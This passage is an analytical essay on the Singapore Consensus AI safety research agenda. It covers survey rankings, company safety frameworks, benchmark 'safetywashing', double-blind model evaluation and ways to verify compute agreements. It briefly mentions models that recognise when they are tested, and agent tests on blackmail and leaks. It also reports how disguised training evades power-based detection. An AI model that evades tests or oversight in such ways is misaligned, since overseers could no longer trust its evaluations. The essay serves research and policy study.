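Joe O'Brien works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, like Guest and Williams. (He is not the O'Brien whose team removed biological hazards from training data.) He and his colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 (about 10%) did. The survey closed in March 2025, before the first Singapore conference. Respondents rated only the areas they knew, so each area received about five ratings on average.

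Respondents rated each area's importance and tractability from 1 to 5. The importance rating measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability rating measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of at most 25.

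| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether a model deceives, schemes, manipulates people or understands its own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
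| 4 | Tools for overseeing what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests for cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 74 | Why oversized models still learn well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of the algorithms used in training | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of the training process | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The ranking covers only 76 areas because the other 29 had too few ratings. Practical testing and monitoring ranked high, while the theory of how neural networks learn ranked last.

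The top rankings are fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the first-placed area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, it would have dropped to sixth. The results are more robust for overseeing agents, which had nine raters, and for detecting hidden capabilities, which came sixth with 16 raters. The experts disagreed little about either. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional.

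The survey areas do not map neatly onto the Singapore headings, but a rough match is possible:

| Singapore heading | Areas that ranked high | Areas that ranked lower |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities (2nd, 3rd and 5th) | Making evaluations more robust (25th) |
| Development | Managing conflicts between values (10th); checking that interpretability methods work (13th) | Formal verification (54th); targeted changes to a model, including making it forget things (67th) |
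| Control | Oversight of agents (4th); control of untrusted models (15th) | Monitoring and verification built into hardware (49th) |
| Societal resilience | Largely outside the survey | Largely outside the survey |

The Singapore documents include all the areas the experts rated highest, and the 2026 edition's emphasis on biological misuse, cyberattacks and agents fits the survey well. But the 2026 edition also emphasises some work that the experts rated poorly, such as making open-weight models forget dangerous knowledge. The experts may have changed their minds since early 2025, as open-weight models have improved. The Singapore documents also list research areas without scores, so they don't show where experts disagree. They include work on building AI systems that engineers can prove are safe, for example, but the twelve experts who rated this area disagreed about it more than about any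 other.

The survey therefore supports the complaint that the Consensus avoids choices, and shows researchers can make them, at least roughly. However, any ranking depends on the budget. Access control, which includes protecting the interfaces through which people use a model, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so it ranked 44th. A government with a billion dollars to spend might reasonably put it near the top.

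*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by the AI security company Irregular, gives two top-ten lists, one ranked by importance and the other by cost-effectiveness. Irregular found that shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response gave the best value for money. The most important priorities tended to need governments, large partnerships or deep technical research, and many were among the hardest to carry out. The *Singapore Consensus* could have included similar rankings without implying that one order suits everyone.

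Better rankings would not remove every obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues name shortages of money and skilled researchers as bottlenecks, alongside uncertainty about what to study. Of the 31 respondents who prioritised work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five volunteered that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent.

### Methods that companies do not use

The importance question in the survey assumed that someone would put the solutions into practice, which sceptics doubt. In 2025, the Consensus, in the text that Singapore AISI published, called technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for safety. In 2026 it went much further. It said that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, and it declined to claim that scientific progress was sufficient "or even the main bottleneck" in managing risk. Researchers had predicted some prominent incidents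 and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone did not get companies to act.

The source does not list these incidents, so nobody can check how many there were. Sexual deepfakes are probably the clearest example. The 2026 edition describes the science of child safety as comparatively mature, with standardisation and adoption among the main constraints. It also notes that some commercial providers lacked effective safeguards against "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs. Similarly, methods for labelling AI-generated content are imperfect, but the largest barrier is getting companies to agree on a standard and build it into their products.

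*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) offers firmer evidence. Twelve AI companies have published frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

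| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best of every peer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, meaning safeguards and their upkeep | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies least need new science. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Other industries have long had both.

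These figures measure companies' written promises, and their practices may be better or worse. Two of the report's co-authors, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, later contributed to the 2026 Consensus, so they are not outside critics either. They evidently see no contradiction between setting research priorities and complaining that companies neglect what is already known.

Companies may also have a legal reason to keep their promises vague. A California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so promising less reduces the risk of a fine. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry. Under such a clause, one careless developer in a rival country could give careful developers an excuse to do less, even if scientists in both countries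 agreed on research topics.

Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that market forces may be too weak to make AI safe. They see mandatory audits as a hedge against this, though they admit mandates could burden innovators without making anyone much safer. They also single out China as a country that builds many frontier systems but lags on independent assessment. If they are right, laws requiring audits in rival states might achieve more than another agreed list of research priorities.

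According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence is lacking on how to encourage or enforce the use of safety methods, how far companies keep their voluntary commitments, and what stops them. How to get safety methods adopted is also a research question, but much of it belongs to policy research, which both editions of the Singapore Consensus exclude. The Consensus thus identifies a major obstacle but leaves most of the work on it outside its agenda.

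For other problems, there is no adequate method to adopt. A law could require tests for loss of control, but they would be of little use for models that recognise when they are being tested. In risk analysis, the best practices of all twelve companies combined would earn a framework score of only 39%, and for loss of control most companies describe open research questions where they should describe safeguards. Even for sexual deepfakes, researchers have yet to find protections that survive when someone retrains an open-weight model.

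The sceptics are therefore right that research priorities are not the bottleneck for many current harms, but their argument is much weaker for the newer risks that the Singapore Consensus emphasises most. A shared research agenda is more useful where companies have no reliable safety methods to adopt.

### Harms and regions outside the list

People from other places or professions might have written a different list. Both editions concentrate on general-purpose AI, and the 2026 edition explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. A program that only scores loan applicants or flags welfare claims for fraud would also be out of scope, though it can seriously harm people who have never used a chatbot.

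No one appears to have published this objection to the Singapore Consensus under their own name in 2025 or 2026. The wider concern predates the first Singapore conference. Two months earlier, in February 2025, Brookings (2025) held an event on AI safety and the "global majority", the regions where most of the world's people live. Its speakers represented Africa, the Caribbean, Southeast Asia, Latin America and Oceania.

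The *Singapore Consensus* conceded part of the point in 2026, acknowledging that much of the world was not part of the conversation, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI. Contributors that year included someone from India's technology ministry and someone from the UN Development Programme, but most came from Singapore, China, North America and Europe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls for more research on how risks vary between regions, especially in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Without that research, it is hard to say which topics a more representative group would have given higher priority.

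A ranking could make this problem worse. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues dropped all the areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, and all the research on systems other than language models, because two or fewer people had rated them on at least one question. The organisers had spread invitations fairly evenly, but the replies were uneven, and most respondents who gave their background were computer scientists or machine-learning researchers. A funder could easily mistake these missing scores for low ones. The definition of severe harm also favours sudden disasters over small injustices that affect millions of people.

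This puts critics of the Consensus at odds with each other. A shorter, ranked list would be more useful to a funder, but it would probably leave out even more of what people elsewhere care about. The Consensus is a poor guide to spending because it is so broad, but its breadth is also why it at least mentions bias, education and labour markets.

Defenders of the Singapore Consensus say it gives smaller countries a voice they would otherwise lack. Eileen Donahoe cited the Consensus and the International AI Safety Report as meaningful contributions from middle powers and global majority states, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. This is true of Singapore, but Singapore is a rich city with its own AI safety institute, and its success is weak evidence that Kenya or Peru had any influence.

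Officials from Singapore's IMDA, which helped write the Consensus, make a more modest claim in *Strengthening global AI Safety*. They grant that Southeast Asia has governance concerns beyond the listed priorities and describe other projects that address regional needs. In one, experts from countries including Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam tested AI models for problems with local languages and values. Such testing is probably a better way to find regional harms than adding another priority to a global list.

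### Uses of a broad list

The IMDA officials also describe the Consensus as a roadmap that keeps local work in line with international practice, a common language for working across borders, and an encouragement to universities to take up safety research. They helped organise the conference, so they would naturally think well of the result, but none of these uses requires a ranking.

The last one may matter most in countries where few people work on AI safety. A professor who wants to start a research group can show a sceptical dean that scientists from Tsinghua and Berkeley, and staff from OpenAI and Alibaba, put their names to a document that treats the subject as serious. The professor can then choose a problem that suits the group's skills, which is easier with a long list than a short one. The common language is less secure, because the Consensus seems to use "verification" in two senses.

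A broad list can also guide a funder who has already chosen a field. A foundation that works on preventing pandemics does not need to know whether biological security matters more than child safety. It would find uplift studies, filters for training data and the screening of DNA orders under the 2026 edition's heading for biological and chemical security, and it could ask specialists to rank them. Funders may not use the list this way.

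## Can safety research be separated from capabilities and secrets?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls better evaluation of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest, while Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluation among the harder areas for rivals to work on together. They are mostly addressing different issues. The Consensus focuses on the results, since every country is better off if someone can tell reliably whether a new model would help an attacker, whereas Bucknall and colleagues focus on what partners must reveal to each other while building and running the tests. A government could be glad to learn that a foreign model is harmless and still refuse to explain how its own experts write their tests.

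The two positions do conflict over elicitation, which the Consensus calls for improving and Bucknall and colleagues think could be particularly sensitive to share. How serious the conflict is depends on how much safety work also improves AI systems and how much of a test the partners must show each other.

### How closely safety scores follow capability

Until 2024, people argued about capability externalities mostly from intuition. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure part of the problem in three steps:

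1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical questions, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the twelve on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its value on that combination, which captured about 71% of the variation. The large Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.
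3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with the safest first, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

For n models without ties, that correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two lists rank four models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 80%. A reversed order gives −100%. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40% low.

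| Benchmark or measure | What counts as safer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Confidence that matches accuracy | 95.5% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on overseeing stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
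| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The Brier score and calibration error are meant to measure the same thing, and both rows show the correlation with accuracy on a knowledge test. The correlations differ because the Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an answer is right. If two models are both perfectly calibrated, one that is right 95% of the time scores about 0.05, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, which is worse. A developer could therefore report a better "safety" score just by training a more accurate model. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they found that around half of the safety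 benchmarks were vulnerable to it.

The WMDP result is less surprising than it looks, because a model loses points on that benchmark for knowing things.

These correlations are only indirect evidence about what a state would give away. Capable models do well on ETHICS, perhaps because they understand the questions better, but this doesn't show that research on machine ethics makes models more capable. To find that out, someone would have to apply a safety method to one model and measure its capabilities before and after. Ren and colleagues mention holding the model constant, but say researchers easily drop this practice in later work.

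### What later studies confirmed and changed

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 48 usable benchmarks, and confirmed much of the older result. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other tests of the same property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

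Ren and colleagues found most bias tests fairly independent of capability, but Desai and colleagues later found that the accuracy score on BBQ, a widely used bias test, follows reasoning ability more closely than it follows other bias tests. One BBQ question mentions that a woman and a man often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

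Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks that use another AI model to grade answers resembled each other more than benchmarks about the same property did. Some of the correlations from 2024 may therefore reflect the design of the tests.

For AI agents, the link between safety and capability looks weaker. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared up to 22 models, measuring capability with two knowledge tests. On the same percentage scale, capability correlated at 60% with success on customer-service tasks, 8% with resistance to jailbreaks, and −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the group to about 40 models, the two safety correlations moved to 34% and −16%, though neither change was statistically clear. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests also disappeared when they went from seven models to 18,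 so small studies of this kind deserve little trust.

Their data show another way capability can distort a safety score. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. The safest model by that measure was Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the weakest on science questions. It may have scored well partly because it couldn't complete the tasks.

Two other sources support this. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 10% between a model's general quality and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that safety-specific training reduced vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would predict. This finding is the closest thing here to evidence about a method, but it doesn't establish whether the training also made the agents more capable.

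Together, the studies suggest that refusing harmful requests and resisting attacks are fairly distinct from general capability. Refusal can even reduce a model's usefulness. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A state that shared research on refusal would probably give away less than one that shared research on truthfulness, where much of the progress is greater accuracy.

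### Why human feedback made models both safer and more useful

Training from human feedback made models both safer and more capable because raters judge several qualities at once when they choose between two answers. Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and one answer gives the correct dose with a warning while the other gets the dose wrong. When the rater picks the first, training rewards both accuracy and caution. Over many thousands of comparisons, the model learns to follow instructions and avoid offensive or dangerous replies. It also learns to be right more often, because people like correct answers.

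Ren and colleagues list a version of this argument among those they call dubious without data, but their data fit it reasonably well. Scores on MT-Bench, which imitates human preferences, correlated with capability about as strongly as the capability benchmarks correlated with each other. Some of the best models without chat training outscored many chat models. These results show that people prefer capable models, but not how much capability the training added.

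The safety gains were also uneven. On average, chat models had a calibration error 11.5% higher than the models they came from. A better way to use human feedback is therefore a product improvement with some safety benefit, and a company would hesitate to give it to a competitor even if their governments were allies.

### What biological and cyber tests can reveal

A biological or cyber test can itself be sensitive. Anyone who obtained a biological test's questions and marking guide would learn which obstacles experts take seriously.

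Cyber tests can reveal a particular country's weaknesses. If a model broke into a realistic copy of a power company's network, a rival that saw the result would learn that the real network was probably weak too.

In 2025 and 2026, developers and institutes mostly published their conclusions but kept the test questions private. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites published findings that leading models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping with virology laboratory protocols. It also cites studies by Anthropic and others on whether models help people plan biological attacks.

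The AILuminate test from MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, covers weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), MLCommons's suppliers wrote the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share them widely even with the working groups that had defined the hazards.

This protects the material, but outsiders then have to trust the verdict. If a developer reports that it found no serious risk, a foreign government cannot tell whether the test was demanding.

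Much of evaluation can be separated from capabilities and secrets. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could jointly evaluate the systems that monitor and control AI without the risks of evaluating the models directly. They also think that writing a benchmark together offers limited opportunity for sabotage, compared with a joint exercise in which each side gets access to the other's models.

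### Testing a model without seeing it

Current versions of double-blind evaluation, in which neither side sees the other's secrets, rely on a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory so that the company running the machine cannot read it. Trask and colleagues describe roughly this procedure:

1. One side rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the machine off but no other privilege.
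2. The chip issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side compares this with the fingerprint it expects, and sends nothing if they differ.
3. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
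5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should get it.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the first trial, which used public material in place of secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model, and the UK AI safety institute supplied biology questions. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, ran the enclave. The evaluation took under two hours. Anthropic could see the evaluation code but not the questions.

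In 2026, Trask and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on two private sets of prompts, keeping the model secret from the prompts' owners and the prompts secret from Google. One set came from AILuminate and contained prompts that no model had ever processed. The other came from Singapore's AI safety institute and covered harmful content in the local context. They believe this was the first test of one organisation's proprietary frontier-class model on another's closed benchmark under mutual secrecy. They give no scores, so the pilot demonstrates the procedure but doesn't show how safe the model is.

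The pilot also fell short of its own design. Gemini relied on proprietary code that the team could not fully replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. The evaluation institute AVERI, which ran the AILuminate test, knew this and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and checked the fingerprint. The test ran on a single graphics processor. Larger models will need clusters, which Trask and colleagues leave to future work. They expect computing to be a smaller obstacle than lawyers and code review.

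Rivals would find some of these compromises much harder to accept. The method assumes that the cloud provider and the chipmaker will not conspire against the user. In the pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and the chips came from Intel and NVIDIA. A Chinese institute would have to trust three American companies, all subject to American law. Using a host in a third country would solve only part of this, since the institute would still have to trust a chipmaker. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would prove that a test ran on the right model while revealing only the final result.

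Revealing only the result of a test is difficult. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded Gemini's answers themselves, so they saw everything it wrote. If a rival's testers did the same with biological questions, they would learn the biological information in the model's answers. An AI judge inside the enclave could grade the answers without showing them to anyone, but in the institutes' joint test of agents, AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases. Double-blind evaluation is already promising for friendly organisations that want to protect trade secrets and keep test questions secret, but its use by rivals to test each other's most dangerous models is still mostly a plan.

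### Whether secrecy still matters

Open publication and open-weight models have made some of this secrecy pointless. A tester in any country can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are already public, and run private questions on their own machines. Testers can also easily check closed models for ordinary safety problems once the models are on sale. Wang and colleagues, five independent researchers, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen side by side without needing any agreement between governments. Published methods are also hard to make secret again. Every developer knows that models do better when they reason step by step, so leaving that technique out of a joint project would protect nothing.

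Test questions are still worth protecting because a leaked test can make a dangerous model look safe. Trask and colleagues cite strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. An open-weight model is also unlikely to know the weak points of a particular country's power network.

Secrecy about what the newest models can do offers only temporary protection. Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, so withholding a dangerous technique may give defenders only a few months. Unless they use that time to patch software, withholding it only delays the problem.

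### From most to least separable

The order below is a judgement, since nobody has measured both the capability gains and the risk to secrets for most of these areas. A government that worried only about secrets would rank training from human feedback much higher.

| Research area | Separation from capabilities | Separation from secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Incident formats and other protocols | Very good: they mostly record what all sides already know, as Bucknall and colleagues argue | Very good: a blank form contains no secrets |
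| The science of evaluation | Very good: Desai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues studied measurement without improving any model | Very good: both used published benchmarks |
| Tests of monitoring and control systems | Probably good: Bucknall and colleagues see less risk than in testing models, but offer no measurements | Fairly good, though a test of a filter in use could reveal its gaps |
| Verification of claims about AI | Good: most of it confirms known facts | Mixed: it may require details of chips or data centres |
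| Refusal and resistance to jailbreaks | Fairly good: correlations of −28% to −43% in Ren and colleagues, and of 8% and then 34% in Wang and colleagues | Mixed: details of successful attacks help people who want to misuse models |
| Tests of ethics, truthfulness and bias | Poor: 82% for ETHICS and 81% for TruthfulQA, and BBQ accuracy follows reasoning | Very good: they need no sensitive knowledge |
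| Shared infrastructure | Mixed: a computing cluster can train models as well as test them | Mixed: general testing software reveals little, but links to national facilities could reveal more |
| Training from human feedback | Poor: people prefer capable models, and MT-Bench correlates with capability at 79% | Good for national secrets, poor for trade secrets |
| Biological and cyber evaluation | Poor: techniques that draw out a model's best performance can also improve products | Poor: tests may contain threat knowledge or expose national weaknesses, and double-blind methods remain unproven between rivals |

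## Joint research on verifying claims about AI

Advocates of cooperation between rivals propose research on verifying claims about AI more often than any other kind of safety research, and Bucknall and colleagues rated it among the less risky areas. It differs from other safety research because neither side can finish it alone. A Chinese laboratory can use an American training method without American approval. But if the Chinese government declares that nobody in China has trained a model above some limit, its proof is useless unless American officials believe it, and they are unlikely to trust a verification device that only Chinese engineers have examined. Chinese officials would be just as wary of an American device in their data centres.

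*Verifying International Agreements on AI* splits the problem into two questions, whether an operator's chips did the work it declared and whether there are other chips or work it didn't declare. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and spies can help with both, and need little new technology. The technical methods fall into three families.

| Method | What the operator claims | What the verifier measures | What the operator can keep secret |
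|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for computing power | This data centre did only the declared work | Number and type of chips, running time, electricity use | The model, the data and the code |
| Proving a model's origin | This model came from this training run, on this data | Fingerprints of the model at each step, and reruns of a few steps | The training method and, in some designs, the data |
| Devices attached to or built into chips | These chips ran this program | Data passing between chips, or a log that the chip signs | Everything except the verdict, if the analysis is secure |

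### Accounting for computing power

The computation in a training run is the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation never reaches 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

Suppose a developer declares a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations on 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips over 30 days. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 days is 2.59 million seconds, so the cluster could have done at most 2.59 × 10²⁵ operations. The declared run implies a utilisation of 19%. If inspectors think a competent team would reach 40%, the same chips could have done 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the declared amount. At 40%, the declared run would have taken 14.5 days, and the developer would have to explain the other 15.5. The chips may have been idle, the code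 may have been inefficient, or there may have been an undeclared second run.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If inspectors know only that it should lie between 35% and 45%, their estimate ranges from 0.91 × 10²⁵ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ operations, a spread of 2.6 × 10²⁴. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposed agreements that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. With a limit of 10²⁴, the uncertainty alone could hide two prohibited runs. It hardly matters with a limit of 10²⁷, which this cluster would need about eight years to reach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating utilisation more accurately as an unsolved research problem.

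Electricity use can help to show what the chips were doing. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so power rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a method that detects this rhythm using a meter on a facility's power supply. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tested eight ways of hiding training. The best one hid it in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, an operator hiding training this way needed 93 to 267% more computing to train an equally good model.

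All of these results come from simulated data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses real measurements, but from only one chip. Kimpson clamped a probe to the chip's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. His detector learned only from permitted work and flagged anything unfamiliar. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training and found all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. Detectors in two earlier studies that Kimpson cites learned from examples of training and reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but some disguises cut their detection rates to below 50%.

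Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to establish a rate. Inspectors could monitor a sample of chips or combine the chips' signals, but nobody has yet shown that the method works for a whole data centre.

The detector also needs an accurate recording of the permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the operator's hardware. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted work out of the recording, the detector raised alarms almost constantly, so an inspector would notice. When the recording included training, the detector could later miss hidden training with no sign of a fault. Testing the detector on known training exposes only some of these failures. Inspectors would therefore need close control over the recording session, which requires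 more access than attaching a meter to a cable would suggest.

Accounting also covers only the data centres that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites using more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, provided nobody tries to hide them. At 40% utilisation, a site a tenth of that size could reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, but around a million chips would remain unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that developers may learn to combine many small clusters for one large run, so inspectors could not safely ignore small sites.

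### Proving where a model came from

A developer might instead prove how it made a particular model. Such a proof could support an agreement to keep dangerous biological data out of training, which cannot be verified by counting operations.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most developed prototype. Training changes a model in many small steps, each using a batch of data. At every step, the prototype records fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the change. It links the records so that nobody can alter one without breaking the chain, and reruns a random 1% of steps to see whether they give the recorded result. A verifier can then check, without learning the training method, whether the developer used a given piece of data.

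If the reruns were the only safeguard, a developer who inserted k false steps would go undetected with probability 0.99ᵏ. That probability is 99% for one false step, 37% for 100, and less than 1% for 500. Liu and Sharma's tests caught nearly all the data changes large enough to matter, and their fingerprints are designed to expose tampering that alters only a few of the model's parameters.

For a model with 2 billion parameters on two chips, the software increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. A 19% increase would lengthen a 30-day run by almost six days, which is tolerable, but Llama 3.1 405B, which the safety institutes tested in 2024, has about 200 times as many parameters.

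The prototype also depends on scrambled software that runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify this software. That assumption is reasonable for their purpose of helping scientists trust each other's published results, but a government with a large intelligence service might well break the scrambling.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that assumption. They show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Liu and Sharma consider them usually too slow, citing a method that needs just under a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, each step for their largest model could take about three minutes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is harder to prove than a single answer from a model because training is long and often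 random, and each step depends on the last. The survey describes a scheme in which a developer commits to its data and model at the start, and auditors later ask questions about them. Each answer comes with a proof, so the auditors can check it without seeing the data.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) uses spot checks to verify narrower claims about how particular data influenced a model. The developer carries out many training runs, and the verifier repeats a few of them. If the results match, the verifier relies on the developer's results for the rest.

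Even a good proof of this kind covers only the model that the developer declared. A state could document one model perfectly and train another in secret, so these methods work best together with an account of all the chips.

### Devices attached to or built into chips

A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that analysts, or software in a secure enclosure, can check whether it fits the declared work. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, engineers could install some taps in existing data centres, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips. Engineers would also have to work out how to tell from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

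Features inside the chip could show more, for example by blocking unapproved system software or keeping a signed log of what the chip ran. The secure enclaves that testers use in double-blind evaluation already do part of this. But the model's owner wanted the enclave to work in those trials, while an owner under an arms-control agreement may want to defeat it. The feature also has to run on every chip all the time.

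These devices are the least mature of the three families, with no published error rates comparable to Kimpson's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* draws on 18 expert interviews and finds a plausible answer to every technical obstacle it identifies. But until research has advanced substantially, according to the paper, a determined state could probably get around both built-in features and external devices. Older chips without suitable security might need replacing, which would be very expensive.

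### What an inspection gives away

Better detection does not always make an agreement easier. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring under any deal must reveal enough for one side to catch the other cheating without giving the inspectors a large military advantage. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

Their model shows why detection matters. One state considers arming in secret. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails the other state notices with probability τ. S is the most that the other state can offer as a reward for keeping the deal, and G is what the cheater would gain from being armed compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out a discount for the future, the deal holds if

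[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, the temptation is 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so the deal holds only if the detection rate τ is at least one in three. If spying alone catches 20% of attempts, the state has to let inspectors in. But what the inspectors learn may improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict. If that advantage is worth more to that state than the deal, it will break the deal and use the advantage.

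Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, even though by then it had nothing to hide. Between the world wars, the most successful agreement limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

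*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that states want to limit military uses of a technology without losing its civilian ones. This makes verification harder for AI, because the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a prohibited model in the afternoon. Inspectors therefore need some idea of what the chips are doing as well as how many there are, which brings them closer to commercial and military secrets.

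The three kinds of method differ in how much they expose. A power meter reveals how busy a data centre is, and perhaps when a large training run begins, but nothing about the model's contents. A spot check that reruns part of the training needs the model and data from those steps, so it would have to take place on a cluster that both sides can guard. A network tap could expose parts of the model itself, and a compromised tap would be well suited to stealing it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that new technology can improve both monitoring and espionage, so it can make arms control easier or harder. For rivals, the most valuable research would raise the chance of detection without revealing anything else. By that standard, power meters look like the best place to start, despite their limits.

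### If a partner weakens the tool

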